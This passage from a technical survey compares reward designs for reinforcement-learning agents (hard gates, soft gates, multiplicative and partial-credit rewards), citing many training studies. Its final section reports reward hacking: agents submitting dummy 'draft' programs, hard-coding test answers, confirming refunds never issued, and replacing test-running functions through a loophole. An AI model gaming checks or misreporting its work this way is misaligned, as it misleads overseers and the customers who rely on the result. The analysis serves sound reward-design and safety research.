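The soft version allowed some reward for wrong answers, and the ungated version took a weighted sum of the two scores. The last column shows the share of wrong answers whose reasoning scored at least 3.

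| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a high reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The test set had only 46 problems, so these accuracies correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers. Three training runs with the hard gate got between 20 and 22 correct. Tu and colleagues also tried nine combinations of the reward's two constants (0.6 and 4 in the formula). The published combination scored highest, and the other eight scored between 39.4% and 42.8%, about the same as the soft and ungated versions. The gate may have helped accuracy, but the choice of constants mattered just as much.

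The last column is better evidence for the argument because it shows how often a judge credits the reasoning in a wrong answer. The instructions capped the score for wrong answers at 3, so about a third of the ungated model's wrong answers received the maximum. The 0% is less informative because a hard gate withholds the reward from wrong answers however the judge rates their reasoning.

### Gated credit for using tools

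Evidence from models that use tools also supports this design. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model to decide which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before giving its verdict. It earns 1 for the right verdict and, only if the verdict is right, another 0.5 for choosing the appropriate search tool.

When Hu and colleagues removed that condition, the model could earn credit for a well-chosen search that led to a wrong verdict, and it searched far too much during both training and testing. When they rewarded only the verdict, it searched too little, guessed from memory and became less accurate. Doubling the tool credit while keeping the condition made no statistically significant difference. In this experiment, whether the credit depended on success mattered more than its size.

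The second test is closer to the refund task. Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and τ²-bench. Their reward adds three scores:

- Format earns 1 if the output is well formed and 0 otherwise.
- The tool call earns 1 if the tool and all its arguments match a reference, and a wrong call can cost 1.
- The reply to the customer earns 0, 0.5 or 1 from a language-model judge, but only if the tool call is exactly right.

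They compared this with two simpler rewards that always counted the judge's score. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Reward | τ-bench | τ²-bench | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for partly correct calls, judge always counts | 30.9 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| Credit for exact calls only, judge always counts | 37.3 | 31.9 | 36.2 |
| Exact calls, penalty for wrong calls, judge gated | 43.9 | 36.5 | 29.6 |

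The gated reward gave the best results on customer service and the worst on general reasoning, and the average across all tests was almost the same in the last two rows. The last row also adds the penalty and the gate together, so either could have produced the gain. Tong and colleagues prefer the third reward because they want replies to be based on correct actions.

A gate determines when the graded score counts but can't make that score accurate, so the judge still mattered a great deal. Replacing the 235B judge with a 27B model while keeping the reward the same lowered the τ-bench average from 43.9% to 25.7%.

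### Why multiplication can work better than a threshold

When the task reward is continuous, a gate needs a threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue for multiplying the scores instead. They studied models' tendency to write ever longer answers during reinforcement learning, so their evidence is about length control, not agents. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the task reward Q by a brevity score S between 0 and 1.

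The alternative is to add the brevity score, so that R = Q + wS. A difference in brevity then affects the advantage with the same weight w whether or not the answer is any good. If every answer in a group fails, the only remaining differences are in length, and training reinforces the shortest failure. With multiplication, an answer's distance from the group's average reward is

QS − mean(QS) = Q × (S − mean S) + mean S × (Q − mean Q) − covariance of Q and S

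The first term multiplies the difference in brevity by the task reward, so brevity counts fully when the answer is perfect and not at all when the task reward is zero. In the experiments, the additive version shortened answers quickly and lowered the task reward at every weight tested, while the multiplicative version kept improving.

When Q can only be 0 or 1, multiplication gives exactly the same reward as a gate that applies the length penalty only to correct answers. Li and colleagues tested such gates at several thresholds in chat training, where rewards are continuous. Every version earned a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and made the answers too short, whereas multiplication matched GRPO's task reward. They blame the sudden change at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the length penalty is 0.2. An answer with a task reward of 0.49 keeps all of it, but if it improves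 to 0.51, the penalty lowers its reward to 0.31, so training discourages the improvement.

OpenEnv's `Gate` doesn't have this problem, because crossing its threshold always raises the reward. So the experiment is stronger evidence against thresholds that switch on a penalty than against gates in general.

Multiplying the task reward by other scores works only if the task reward is never negative. Otherwise, a poor brevity score of 0.5 would raise a reward of −1 to −0.5. Multiplication also compounds small imperfections, so a run that scores 0.9 on each of five factors gets only 0.59.

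Both methods grade successful runs, which can lead training to discourage some of them. Li and colleagues show that if nearly every answer in a group earns the maximum task reward, the longest of those answers cannot have a positive advantage, however small the length penalty. They discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum. Training would similarly discourage a completed refund with a slightly clumsy message if the other three runs in the group were equally successful and more polished.

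### Noisy judges and dependent criteria

Hard gates are most vulnerable when a language model decides whether the requirement holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with rubrics, here meaning lists of criteria that a judge scores one by one. Some criteria make sense only if others hold. An answer shouldn't earn much for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A weighted sum ignores these dependencies, so an answer can still get credit for a criterion when the condition it depends on has failed.

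Their method, GEAR, links each criterion to its prerequisites and uses a soft gate. If the judge gives a criterion the score p, and its prerequisite has the score q, the adjusted score is

p × [q + (1 − q) × m]

If a criterion has several prerequisites, its score is multiplied by one such bracket for each. The floor m is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies.

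Suppose a judge is unsure whether an agent confirmed a customer's identity, and its score for similar conversations varies between 0.45 and 0.55. A hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 switches between no credit and full credit, while a multiplier with a floor of 0.2 varies only between 0.56 and 0.64.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal questions, which the models answered in a single response without tools. They ran each method three times. The table shows average scores.

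| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gates | Soft gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates with both models, probably because they remove too much deserved credit. In human-labelled cases, hard gates kept 23% of the credit whose prerequisites were met, while soft gates kept 65%. Random links between criteria did slightly worse than the weighted sum on the medical questions, so the improvement depends on linking the right criteria.

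A simpler remedy is to write each prerequisite into the text of the criterion and keep the weighted sum. When Lv and colleagues did this, the average across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. Soft gates raised it to 73.3, so the change in wording alone achieved about half of that gain.

A floor weakens deterrence when the requirement is a safety rule. In the earlier example, where an agent completes more refunds by skipping verification, zero reward for detected violations deters the agent only if the checker catches at least 26% of them. If a detected violation keeps 20% of its reward, the checker must catch at least 33%. A soft gate is therefore better suited to requirements that are hard to judge than to rules that a program can check exactly.

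Hard gates can also fail when the checks are reliable but violations are common. The driving benchmark described earlier multiplies a gate by a graded average. Training on that score made the model worse, while training with separately normalised penalties made it better.

### A practitioner's account

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4B search agent with a reward that combines answer correctness with scores for behaviour, such as grounding the answer in retrieved text and avoiding wasted searches. When the reward simply added these scores, the agent could raise it by behaving well while giving wrong answers. Verma reports that one reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and lists a missing or weak correctness gate as the cause to suspect when this happens.

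The solution was to multiply the behavioural scores by a smooth gate,

gate = F1 × σ(F1)

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A completely wrong answer gives a gate of 0, a half-right one 0.31 and a fully correct one 0.73. The agent can no longer earn behavioural credit with a completely wrong answer, but it can still earn some with a partly correct one.

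Verma also trained variants without parts of this design. Without the gate, the agent kept training but did worse. A gate with a constant weight did worse still, so a badly designed gate can be worse than none. With F1 as the only reward, the agent made far too many searches and training collapsed. The judge trained by Hu and colleagues, when rewarded only for the outcome, searched too little. This difference may be because a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, whereas a search agent has to produce the answer itself. An outcome reward neither rewards nor penalizes searching directly, so an agent can end up searching too much or too little.

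The account is more useful as a description of failures than as a measurement. It describes most of these variants in only a few words, and some of the early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about ±16 points. In a standardised comparison, the finished agent averaged 28.2%, while an older 3B agent averaged 33.9%.

Verma also warns that a correctness gate depends on the agent sometimes being right. On a very hard task, almost every attempt fails, so the gate removes the behavioural credit too, and the agent does no better than with an all-or-nothing reward. The smooth gate helps only if some failures are partly correct.

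### What to gate on

Gating on task correctness makes sense when the graded qualities, such as fluent reasoning or busy searching, are easy to fake in a failed run. The graded score also ranks successful runs against each other, which a pure hard gate cannot do. The weakness is that run C earns nothing, so a weak agent loses partial credit that could help it.

A gate on valid output, such as code that compiles or a well-formed tool call, is much easier to pass. Most agents pass it early in training and can then earn credit for progress. But it rules out very little, and all four refund runs would pass. The exact tool match that Tong and colleagues use is much stricter and can reject a valid call that differs from the reference.

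A gate on a safety rule keeps the credit for run C and removes it for B and D. An idle agent passes such a gate, so the graded score must be 0 for doing nothing. The agent must also obey the rule often enough for training to compare passing runs with failing ones. If 90% of early runs break the rule, about 43% of groups of eight contain no run that passes. In that case, it may be better to start with a penalty or a soft gate.

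One reward can use different gates for different parts. For the refund task, let v be 1 if every tool call is valid, g be 1 if the agent kept the verification rule, P be the share of steps completed, and c be 1 if the agent completed all five. Then

R = v × g × (0.8 × P + 0.2 × c × politeness)

The first two gates apply to the whole score, while c applies only to politeness, so politeness earns no credit when the refund is unfinished. If politeness is 0.9 and all tool calls are valid, the four runs earn 0.98, 0, 0.48 and 0. A complete refund that follows the rules earns at least 0.8, and an unfinished one earns at most 0.64.

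## Which design gives a usable and stable training signal

Under a hard gate, every attempt in a group often gets the same reward, which leaves group-relative training with no differences to learn from. Partial credit gives the attempts different rewards, so it produces more updates. Supporters see this as a clear advantage, while critics argue that an update is useful only if it makes complete success more likely. Much of the evidence comes from code generation, where unit tests make it easy to try both rewards on the same problems.

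### How often every attempt fails

If a task has 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right with probability q, it completes the whole task with probability p = q²⁰. The probability that all n attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success per step | Complete success | Groups of 8 that all fail | Groups of 32 that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 35% | 2% |
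| 0.8 | 1.2% | 91% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 99% | 97% |

When the success rate per step drops from 0.9 to 0.8, complete success becomes about ten times rarer, but partial credit falls much less. At 0.8, an attempt completes 16 of the 20 steps on average, and the number varies enough that all eight attempts in a group complete the same number in only about one group in 100,000.

Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes all-fail groups more common than the average success rate suggests. If an agent succeeds 48% of the time on a quarter of its tasks and never on the others, its average is still 12%, but at least 75% of its groups fail entirely. Counting all-fail groups directly is therefore better than estimating them from the average.

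The gate also loses training signal when the agent becomes very good. At a success rate of 0.99 per step, all eight attempts succeed in about 20% of groups. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs and counted the groups in which all attempts failed or all succeeded. With an all-or-nothing reward, usually 60% to 70% of groups had identical rewards.

### Getting more from a hard gate

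One remedy, used in DAPO (a variant of GRPO), is to discard uninformative groups and sample new ones. This fills each batch with useful comparisons, but generating the discarded attempts still uses compute. If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, only about one in 11 groups of eight attempts contains a success, so each useful group takes about 90 attempts.

Li and Shi compared training methods on a chain of four file-editing stages, which the untrained model completed about 8% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, 65% of training iterations produced no update because every attempt had failed. DAPO reduced the share of iterations without an update to 54%, but it generated 5.6 times as many attempts as it used. Giving credit for verified progress reduced that share to 8% with no extra attempts.

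A warm start raises the model's success rate before reinforcement learning begins, usually by training it to imitate demonstrations. The benefit is larger for long tasks. In a task with 20 independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 0.8 to 0.9 makes complete success about ten times as likely.

A curriculum starts with easier tasks, such as short versions of the full task, and moves to longer ones once the agent is reliable. If an agent has a 0.8 chance of success at each step, it completes a five-step task 33% of the time, and all eight attempts fail in only 4% of groups of eight. With ten steps, it completes the task 11% of the time, and 40% of groups fail entirely. A curriculum works best when the designer can cut a task into shorter ones or start the agent partway through.

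Another approach keeps the reward of 1 or 0 but brings back a critic, a model that predicts the reward, as in PPO. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions using search and Python. It divides each run into segments, such as writing a search query, summarising the result and giving the answer. A segment's advantage is the change it causes in the predicted chance of success. The last segment's advantage is the final reward minus the last prediction.

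In one failed run, the agent had to find the birth year of a film's director. Its search returned a passage with the name and birth year, but its summary left out the year. The search received an advantage of +0.28 and the summary −0.22, although the whole run scored 0.

With a 3B model, this method scored an average of 48.0% on five benchmarks over three seeds. When Kumar and colleagues instead compared every segment with the final outcome, using the same rewards, the average fell to 40.9%. When they skipped the critic's separate initial training, it was 39.8%. A critic also needs some successes to learn from. If the agent never succeeds, an accurate critic predicts 0 everywhere and every advantage is 0.

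The method accepts either a binary or a graded final reward, so if plain GRPO performs poorly, the reason may be how it divides credit more than how the designer scored the outcome.

### When partial credit adds a signal

Li and Shi use a standard formula to explain when partial credit can help. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ the progress an attempt made, and β the weight on progress. The variance of the total reward within a group, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

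Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

The covariance, Cov(O, Φ), is positive when successful attempts tend to make more progress than failed ones. In an all-fail group, O is 0 for every attempt, so the first and last terms are 0 and only β²Var(Φ) is left.

For two refund attempts like run C and two like run D, Var(Φ) is 0.01, so with β = 0.5 the total reward has a variance of 0.0025. This is still enough for a full-sized update because GRPO rescales the rewards.

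The covariance term can also be negative. Suppose one attempt succeeds without passing any checkpoints, while another passes every checkpoint but fails. With β = 1, both earn 1, so the progress credit cancels the difference in outcome reward.

When every attempt in a group fails, partial credit adds a training signal only if some attempts get further than others. Li and Shi call this requirement "reachability", because the agent must reach some of the intermediate states. If the agent reaches the first checkpoint in 5% of attempts and never gets further, about a third of groups of eight attempts contain different levels of progress. At 1%, only 8% do. A designer can measure reachability before training by running the agent several times on each task.

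Reachability determines whether partial credit produces an update, but it doesn't guarantee that the update makes complete success more likely. Whether it does depends on how well the progress measure tracks the work that remains.

### Faster and more reliable theorem proving

Progress is unusually easy to measure in Lean because a proof has a list of goals and is complete when none remain. Li and Shi trained models on algebra problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics. The models received a reward for a finished proof and additional credit for any step that reduced the number of goals.

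The table shows how many training iterations each version needed to reach 90% success. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, the algorithms that use gradients to update a model's weights.

| Model | Reward | Optimizer | Iterations to 90% | Final success | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Outcome and progress | Muon | 4.4 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 |
| 4B | Outcome only | Muon | 7.0 | 1.00 | 1 of 5 |
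| 30B | Outcome and progress | Muon | 5.4 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B | Outcome only | Muon | 8.5 | 1.00 | 3 of 5 |
| 30B | Outcome only | AdamW | 19.2 | 0.97 | 0 of 5 |

The averages leave out runs that diverged, so the 8.5 comes from only two runs. The difference in stability is clearer when the two model sizes are combined. With Muon, four of ten outcome-only runs diverged, and none of the ten with progress credit did. If the reward made no difference to stability, all four diverged runs would be outcome-only about 4% of the time.

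The optimizer matters too. With AdamW, the outcome reward alone was stable, but it took more than three times as long as progress credit with Muon. The table has no run that combines AdamW with progress credit, so it doesn't show whether progress credit would also speed up training with AdamW.

Progress credit made training faster and more reliable, but it did not raise the final success rate because the surviving runs all ended at or near perfect success. Li and Shi also report an apparent 2.4-times speed-up in a single early run, which reversed when they repeated the same configuration. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between single runs.

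### No measurable progress in software repair

In Li and Shi's study of software repair, by contrast, partial credit added no signal beyond the gate. They examined 48 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and measured progress as the share of initially failing tests that a patch fixed. Two-thirds of the bugs had only one such test, so partial credit was identical to the gate. On the others, a 30B model made 156 attempts without fixing any tests, so Var(Φ) was 0.

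In a separate experiment, Li and Shi still produced updates by rewarding behaviour. Their 8B agent earned credit for running tests and making edits, and lost credit for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested. By the end of training, it took 6.5 productive actions per attempt in one run and 11.4 in another, compared with about 1.5 for agents trained on outcomes alone. Task success stayed at essentially zero with both rewards. The signal was usable and the agent learned from it, but the 8B model was probably too small for this behaviour to lead to working patches.

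### A controlled comparison of pass-rate rewards

The most direct test of the critics' argument is the code-generation study by Li and colleagues, which compares a binary reward with the share of unit tests passed. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 updates, and for each update the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, for a total of about 786,000 attempts per run.

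They trained all three models with GRPO and one also with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The other training settings were the same for both rewards. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model and method | Binary, one attempt | Pass rate, one attempt | Binary, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
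|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first under the pass-rate reward, but the version trained on the binary reward caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies differences in partial credit when complete successes are rare.

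By the end of training, the pass-rate reward had not increased the share of test problems solved within 16 attempts in any of the four settings. The evidence that it reduced that share is weaker. In the first row, the two-point gap comes from 15 problems that only the model trained with the binary reward solved and 8 that only the model trained with the pass-rate reward solved. Chance could easily produce that split, although the binary reward was also slightly ahead in the other three rows.

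Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The first gave harder tests more weight, and the model scored 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. The second used pass rates as the reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the rest, and the model scored 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as with the binary reward throughout.

The second variant is a reasonable test of whether a partial-credit warm-up helps an agent that can already learn from a gate. After training with the binary reward alone, the model could solve about 77% of the training problems in at least one attempt. The variant is weaker evidence about tasks on which the agent almost never succeeds, which is where Shang and colleagues suggest such a warm-up.

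### Why the extra updates did not help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the two rewards are nearly the same because programs tend to pass or fail all their tests together. Among groups with any difference in pass rate, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates.

They then examined the direction of the updates. They took an early version of the model and 392 problems it had failed in all 16 attempts, and used a stronger model to find a correct solution to each. After one update based on the failed attempts, they checked whether the correct solution had become more likely.

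With pass-rate rewards, the failed attempts produced updates, but these changed the likelihood of the correct solution by close to zero. Adding a rewritten correct solution to each group made the update clearly raise the likelihood of the original correct solution under either reward.

The reason is that attempts in the same group often pushed the model in opposite directions. In one problem, the program has to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt divided enormous numbers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another used a more promising method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward reinforced the first approach and discouraged the second.

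To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to sort failed attempts into near misses and dead ends. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 36.5% of those 318, the highest-scoring dead end passed more tests than the highest-scoring near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, training reinforced at least one dead end while discouraging at least one near miss.

The second figure depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 21.5% to 26.6%, depending on the instructions. The first figure also means that the best near miss scored at least as well as the best dead end in nearly two-thirds of the mixed groups, so pass rates are a flawed but still useful guide. The test of update direction follows only one correct program per problem, so it would miss an update that favoured a different correct solution.

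### Denser rewards that did help

Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that a plain pass rate mostly did worse than a binary reward, but they then improved on both. They attribute the pass rate's weaker results to the large number of easy tests. On 53% of the problems in their analysis, over 90% of the tests were ones that the untrained model passed more than 80% of the time. A program can therefore score above average mainly by passing more easy tests, even if it makes no progress on the hard ones.

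Their method, VeRPO, weights each test by

weight = e^(−2ρ) / (number of tests of similar difficulty)

where ρ is the share of current attempts that pass the test. The numerator favours hard tests. The denominator stops a large set of easy tests from dominating the total.

Suppose there are 100 easy tests with ρ = 0.95 and 10 hard tests with ρ = 0.2. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A's pass rate is 82% and B's is 50%. Under VeRPO, passing an easy test adds about 0.0015 to the score and passing a hard one adds about 0.067, so A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.41.

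VeRPO adds this score for each program to a separate reward for eventually passing every test. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B could submit up to four programs per problem and saw the test results after each one. The table shows success rates in per cent on two sets of difficult programming problems.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Plain pass rate | 29.6 | 29.4 |
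| VeRPO, outcome reward only | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| VeRPO, weighted tests only | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| VeRPO, both rewards | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces. When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the partial credit, the gain fell to about three points, so partial credit accounts for about six. The version without it still differed from ordinary GRPO, for example by giving more reward to solutions found in fewer turns. Across six benchmarks, the full method's gain averaged 3.1 points when the model had up to four tries, but only 1.3 points when it had one.

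*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler reward. It ran the tests in order, counted how many a program passed before its first failure, divided by the total and squared the result. A program that first fails on the 11th of 20 tests receives a reward of (10/20)² = 0.25. Squaring makes later tests worth more, so the model gains less from passing only the early ones.

Qwen3-4B-2507 was trained to solve problems and to revise its own solutions. On two versions of LiveCodeBench, the untrained model solved 62.7% and 55.2% of the problems in a single attempt. Training raised these rates to 64.2% and 55.4% with a binary reward, 68.2% and 59.9% with the unsquared score, and 70.4% and 61.6% with the squared score.

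### Why the studies disagree

| | Li and colleagues | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Share of tests passed | Tests weighted by difficulty, plus outcome | Share passed before first failure, squared |
| Attempts per problem | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Attempts per batch | 1,024 | 320 | 256 |
| Result against binary reward | Level or slightly lower | Up to 8.8 points higher | About 6 points higher |

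Weighting explains part of the disagreement. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the plain pass rate and mostly confirmed that it is no better than a binary reward. But difficulty weights alone are not enough. Li and colleagues found that they did not help, and in *Beyond Binary* the weights beat the binary reward on Codeforces but not on LiveCodeBench. The correction for the number of easy tests also seems to matter.

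The binary baselines also differ in strength. In *RefineRL*, binary training barely improved on the untrained model, so it was an easy baseline to beat. With only eight attempts per problem, every attempt may have failed on many problems. The AppWorld agent described earlier needed 32 attempts per task to get its best results from a hard gate. *RefineRL* is therefore stronger evidence that partial credit helps when attempts are limited than that it improves on a well-trained binary baseline.

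Training length could matter. In Li and colleagues' experiment, rewarding pass rates gave an early lead that later disappeared, so a shorter experiment might have stopped while partial credit was still ahead. Training length is less likely to explain VeRPO's advantage, because VeRPO was level with ordinary GRPO for the first 50 updates and pulled ahead from about the 80th. But *Beyond Binary* does not state the total number of updates, so it is unclear whether the binary version would eventually have caught up.

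### From programs to agents

All three code studies use competitive programming problems, and Li and colleagues identify agentic software development as an open question. Partial credit is more promising for agents, partly because their checkpoints are often steps they have to complete anyway. Every valid refund requires verifying the customer's identity, whereas a program can pass 84% of its tests with a method that has to be thrown away.

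The second difference is that an agent's run consists of separate actions. The pass-rate study gave every part of a program the same credit, while ProCredit's gains on AppWorld came from crediting individual turns. This suggests that the negative result for pass rates applies most directly to agents whose partial credit is spread over the whole run.

But agents can also learn to make partial progress without completing the task, as BEACON's agent did when its advantages left out the final outcome. Weighted partial credit with a separate outcome reward, which worked in *Beyond Binary*, therefore seems a sensible starting point for agents too.

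Having several agents complicates training further, because each agent sees a different history. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu et al., 2025) gave each agent a reward for the team's result plus a local reward for its own part. When one agent wrote a program and another wrote tests for it, the programmer's local reward was its program's pass rate. The tester's local reward was the share of its tests that a known correct solution passed.

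Their method, AT-GRPO, samples four possible responses from one agent at one point in the conversation, compares them and continues from the highest-scoring one. Ordinary GRPO instead compared responses that followed different histories. With an 8B model and the same kind of rewards, the results were very different:

| Training | Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | CodeContests (programming) |
|---|---|---|
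| None | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 30.0 | 10.3 |
| AT-GRPO | 96.0 | 18.1 |

The comparison shows that a dense reward can make a system worse if training compares attempts that faced different situations, though it doesn't isolate the effect of local rewards. Partial credit also seems to have a practical advantage, because AT-GRPO needs a score at every turn to choose which response to continue from. If the reward came only at the end of the task, the agents would have to play out all four responses before choosing one.

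### Introducing strict rules gradually

Adding rules to a gate makes it more likely that every attempt in a group fails. If an agent completes a task in 12% of its attempts and follows the rules in a fifth of those, only 2.4% of its attempts pass. About 82% of groups of eight then contain no passing attempt.

A designer can start with a penalty or a soft gate and tighten it later, or add the rules in stages. An agent that obeys each of ten independent rules 80% of the time obeys all ten in only 11% of attempts, but it obeys the first three in 51%. If breaking an omitted rule helps the agent succeed, however, training strengthens a habit that the agent has to unlearn when the rule is added. The rules that the agent could benefit from breaking should therefore come first.

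No reward schedule helps if the agent never takes the required action. To show this, Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the change appeared to succeed but had no effect. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its prompt stated the rule.

Training with outcome rewards, DAPO or progress credit ended with no successes. After Li and Shi added a single scripted demonstration, the agent reached a 100% success rate on tasks it had not seen in training. When a task has a strict rule about the order of actions, it is therefore worth first checking whether the agent ever follows that order by itself. If it doesn't, a few demonstrations are likely to help more than a finer reward.

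### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train agents on long tasks with three rewards: a hard gate, partial credit assigned to the whole run, and partial credit assigned to the action that earned it. Each version would get the same number of attempts, counting discarded ones, and would train until it stopped improving. Researchers would tune optimizer settings separately for each reward, then compare strict success rates on new tasks.

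They would also need to vary how often the agent succeeds before training, for example from almost never to about half the time. Most differences in the published comparisons are only a few points, so each version would need at least five training runs. A fourth version could start with partial credit and switch to the gate after the agent begins to succeed.

If partial credit performed better only early in training, it would be most useful as a warm-up. If all the versions eventually performed equally well, the choice would depend on compute and stability. If credit for individual actions still performed better after the hard gate had stopped improving, that would be evidence that denser rewards do more than speed up learning.

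## How each design is gamed

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, several of which are cases of reward gaming. The reward design affects which cheats earn reward. Under partial credit, an agent can collect points for steps without ever finishing the task. Under a hard gate, it can pass the check without doing the work, and under a penalty, it can break the rule in ways the detector doesn't cover.

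### Collecting credit without finishing

In the refund task, an agent could verify the customer, look up the order, check eligibility and then send a confirmation for a refund it never issued. Partial credit gives this run 0.8, more than the 0.6 it gives Run C, which stopped after the same three steps without misleading anyone.

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems in Lua, a language with relatively little public code to learn from. Normally, a program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, they also gave 0.2 to a program that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model then often called its answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". The table shows the percentage of problems that each model fully solved.

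| Reward | Held-out Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 24.76 | 23.00 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.33 | 18.57 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.62 | 20.16 |

The LiveCodeBench gap is weak evidence, because two other runs with the ordinary reward scored only 19.87 and 21.58. The Codeforces gap is much larger, but that test has just 105 problems. The model trained with the extra credit still did better than the untrained model, which solved 11% of LiveCodeBench.

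A short calculation shows why the draft was attractive. Let p be the chance that a genuine attempt solves the problem and r the chance that it runs without an error. The average rewards are

genuine attempt: p + 0.2 × (r − p)

draft: 0.2

The draft earns more whenever p is below (1 − r)/4. If half of the model's genuine programs crash, the draft earns more on any problem the model solves less than 12.5% of the time. On a problem the model can't solve at all, the draft always earns at least as much.

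Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving partial credit to programs that passed only the public tests, which the model could see in the prompt. The model learned to hard-code the answers, so they went back to a reward of 1 or 0. Dropping partial credit may hinder learning less than one would expect, because a model with a starting accuracy of only 0.09% began learning an unfamiliar programming language with the all-or-nothing reward.

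Another response is to make the credit harder to fake, as Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) do in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs for Kaggle data-science competitions. Each program has to import its libraries, load the data, build a model, train it and run it on the test set. Before each program runs, a separate copy of the original model inserts print statements to mark these stages. A text search then finds the printed messages in the program's output, and each one earns 0.1. A program that fails completely scores −10, while one that produces a valid submission earns its competition score, usually between −1 and 1.

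Training never updates the copy that inserts the markers, so the copy can't learn to inflate the score. Yang and colleagues point out that if the agent wrote its own markers, it could earn credit by printing them without doing the steps. They don't report an experiment comparing the two arrangements. The safeguard also seems incomplete. The text search matches a line regardless of who wrote it, so an agent that happened to print "loaded data" itself might still get the credit. Randomizing the marker phrases for each program would prevent this.

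An agent also has more reason to settle for partial credit when the credit is large. In *Agnostics*, running without an error was worth as much as a 20% chance of solving the problem. If Yang and colleagues add the markers to the −10, as their description suggests, all five together are worth about as much as a 5% chance of a valid submission, so an agent that can sometimes finish has little reason to settle for them.

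Giving credit for progress only when the task succeeds removes the incentive to earn partial credit without solving the task. In *H2R*, about a third of wrong answers earned high reasoning scores when there was no such gate. Stricter checks alone would stop the hard-coded drafts, but not the shortcut described earlier, in which a program passes 84% of its tests with a method that can't pass the rest, because the program does meet the requirements for partial credit.

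### Passing the final check without doing the task

A gate gives no reward for the false confirmation if it checks whether the refund was issued. But it gives full reward to anything that passes the check. If the verifier reads only the shop's records, an agent that marks a refund as paid without sending any money gets a reward of 1.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. They deliberately left a loophole that let a program replace the function that runs the tests. The prompt did not encourage cheating, but in all ten training runs on hard problems, answers that used the loophole eventually outnumbered correct ones.

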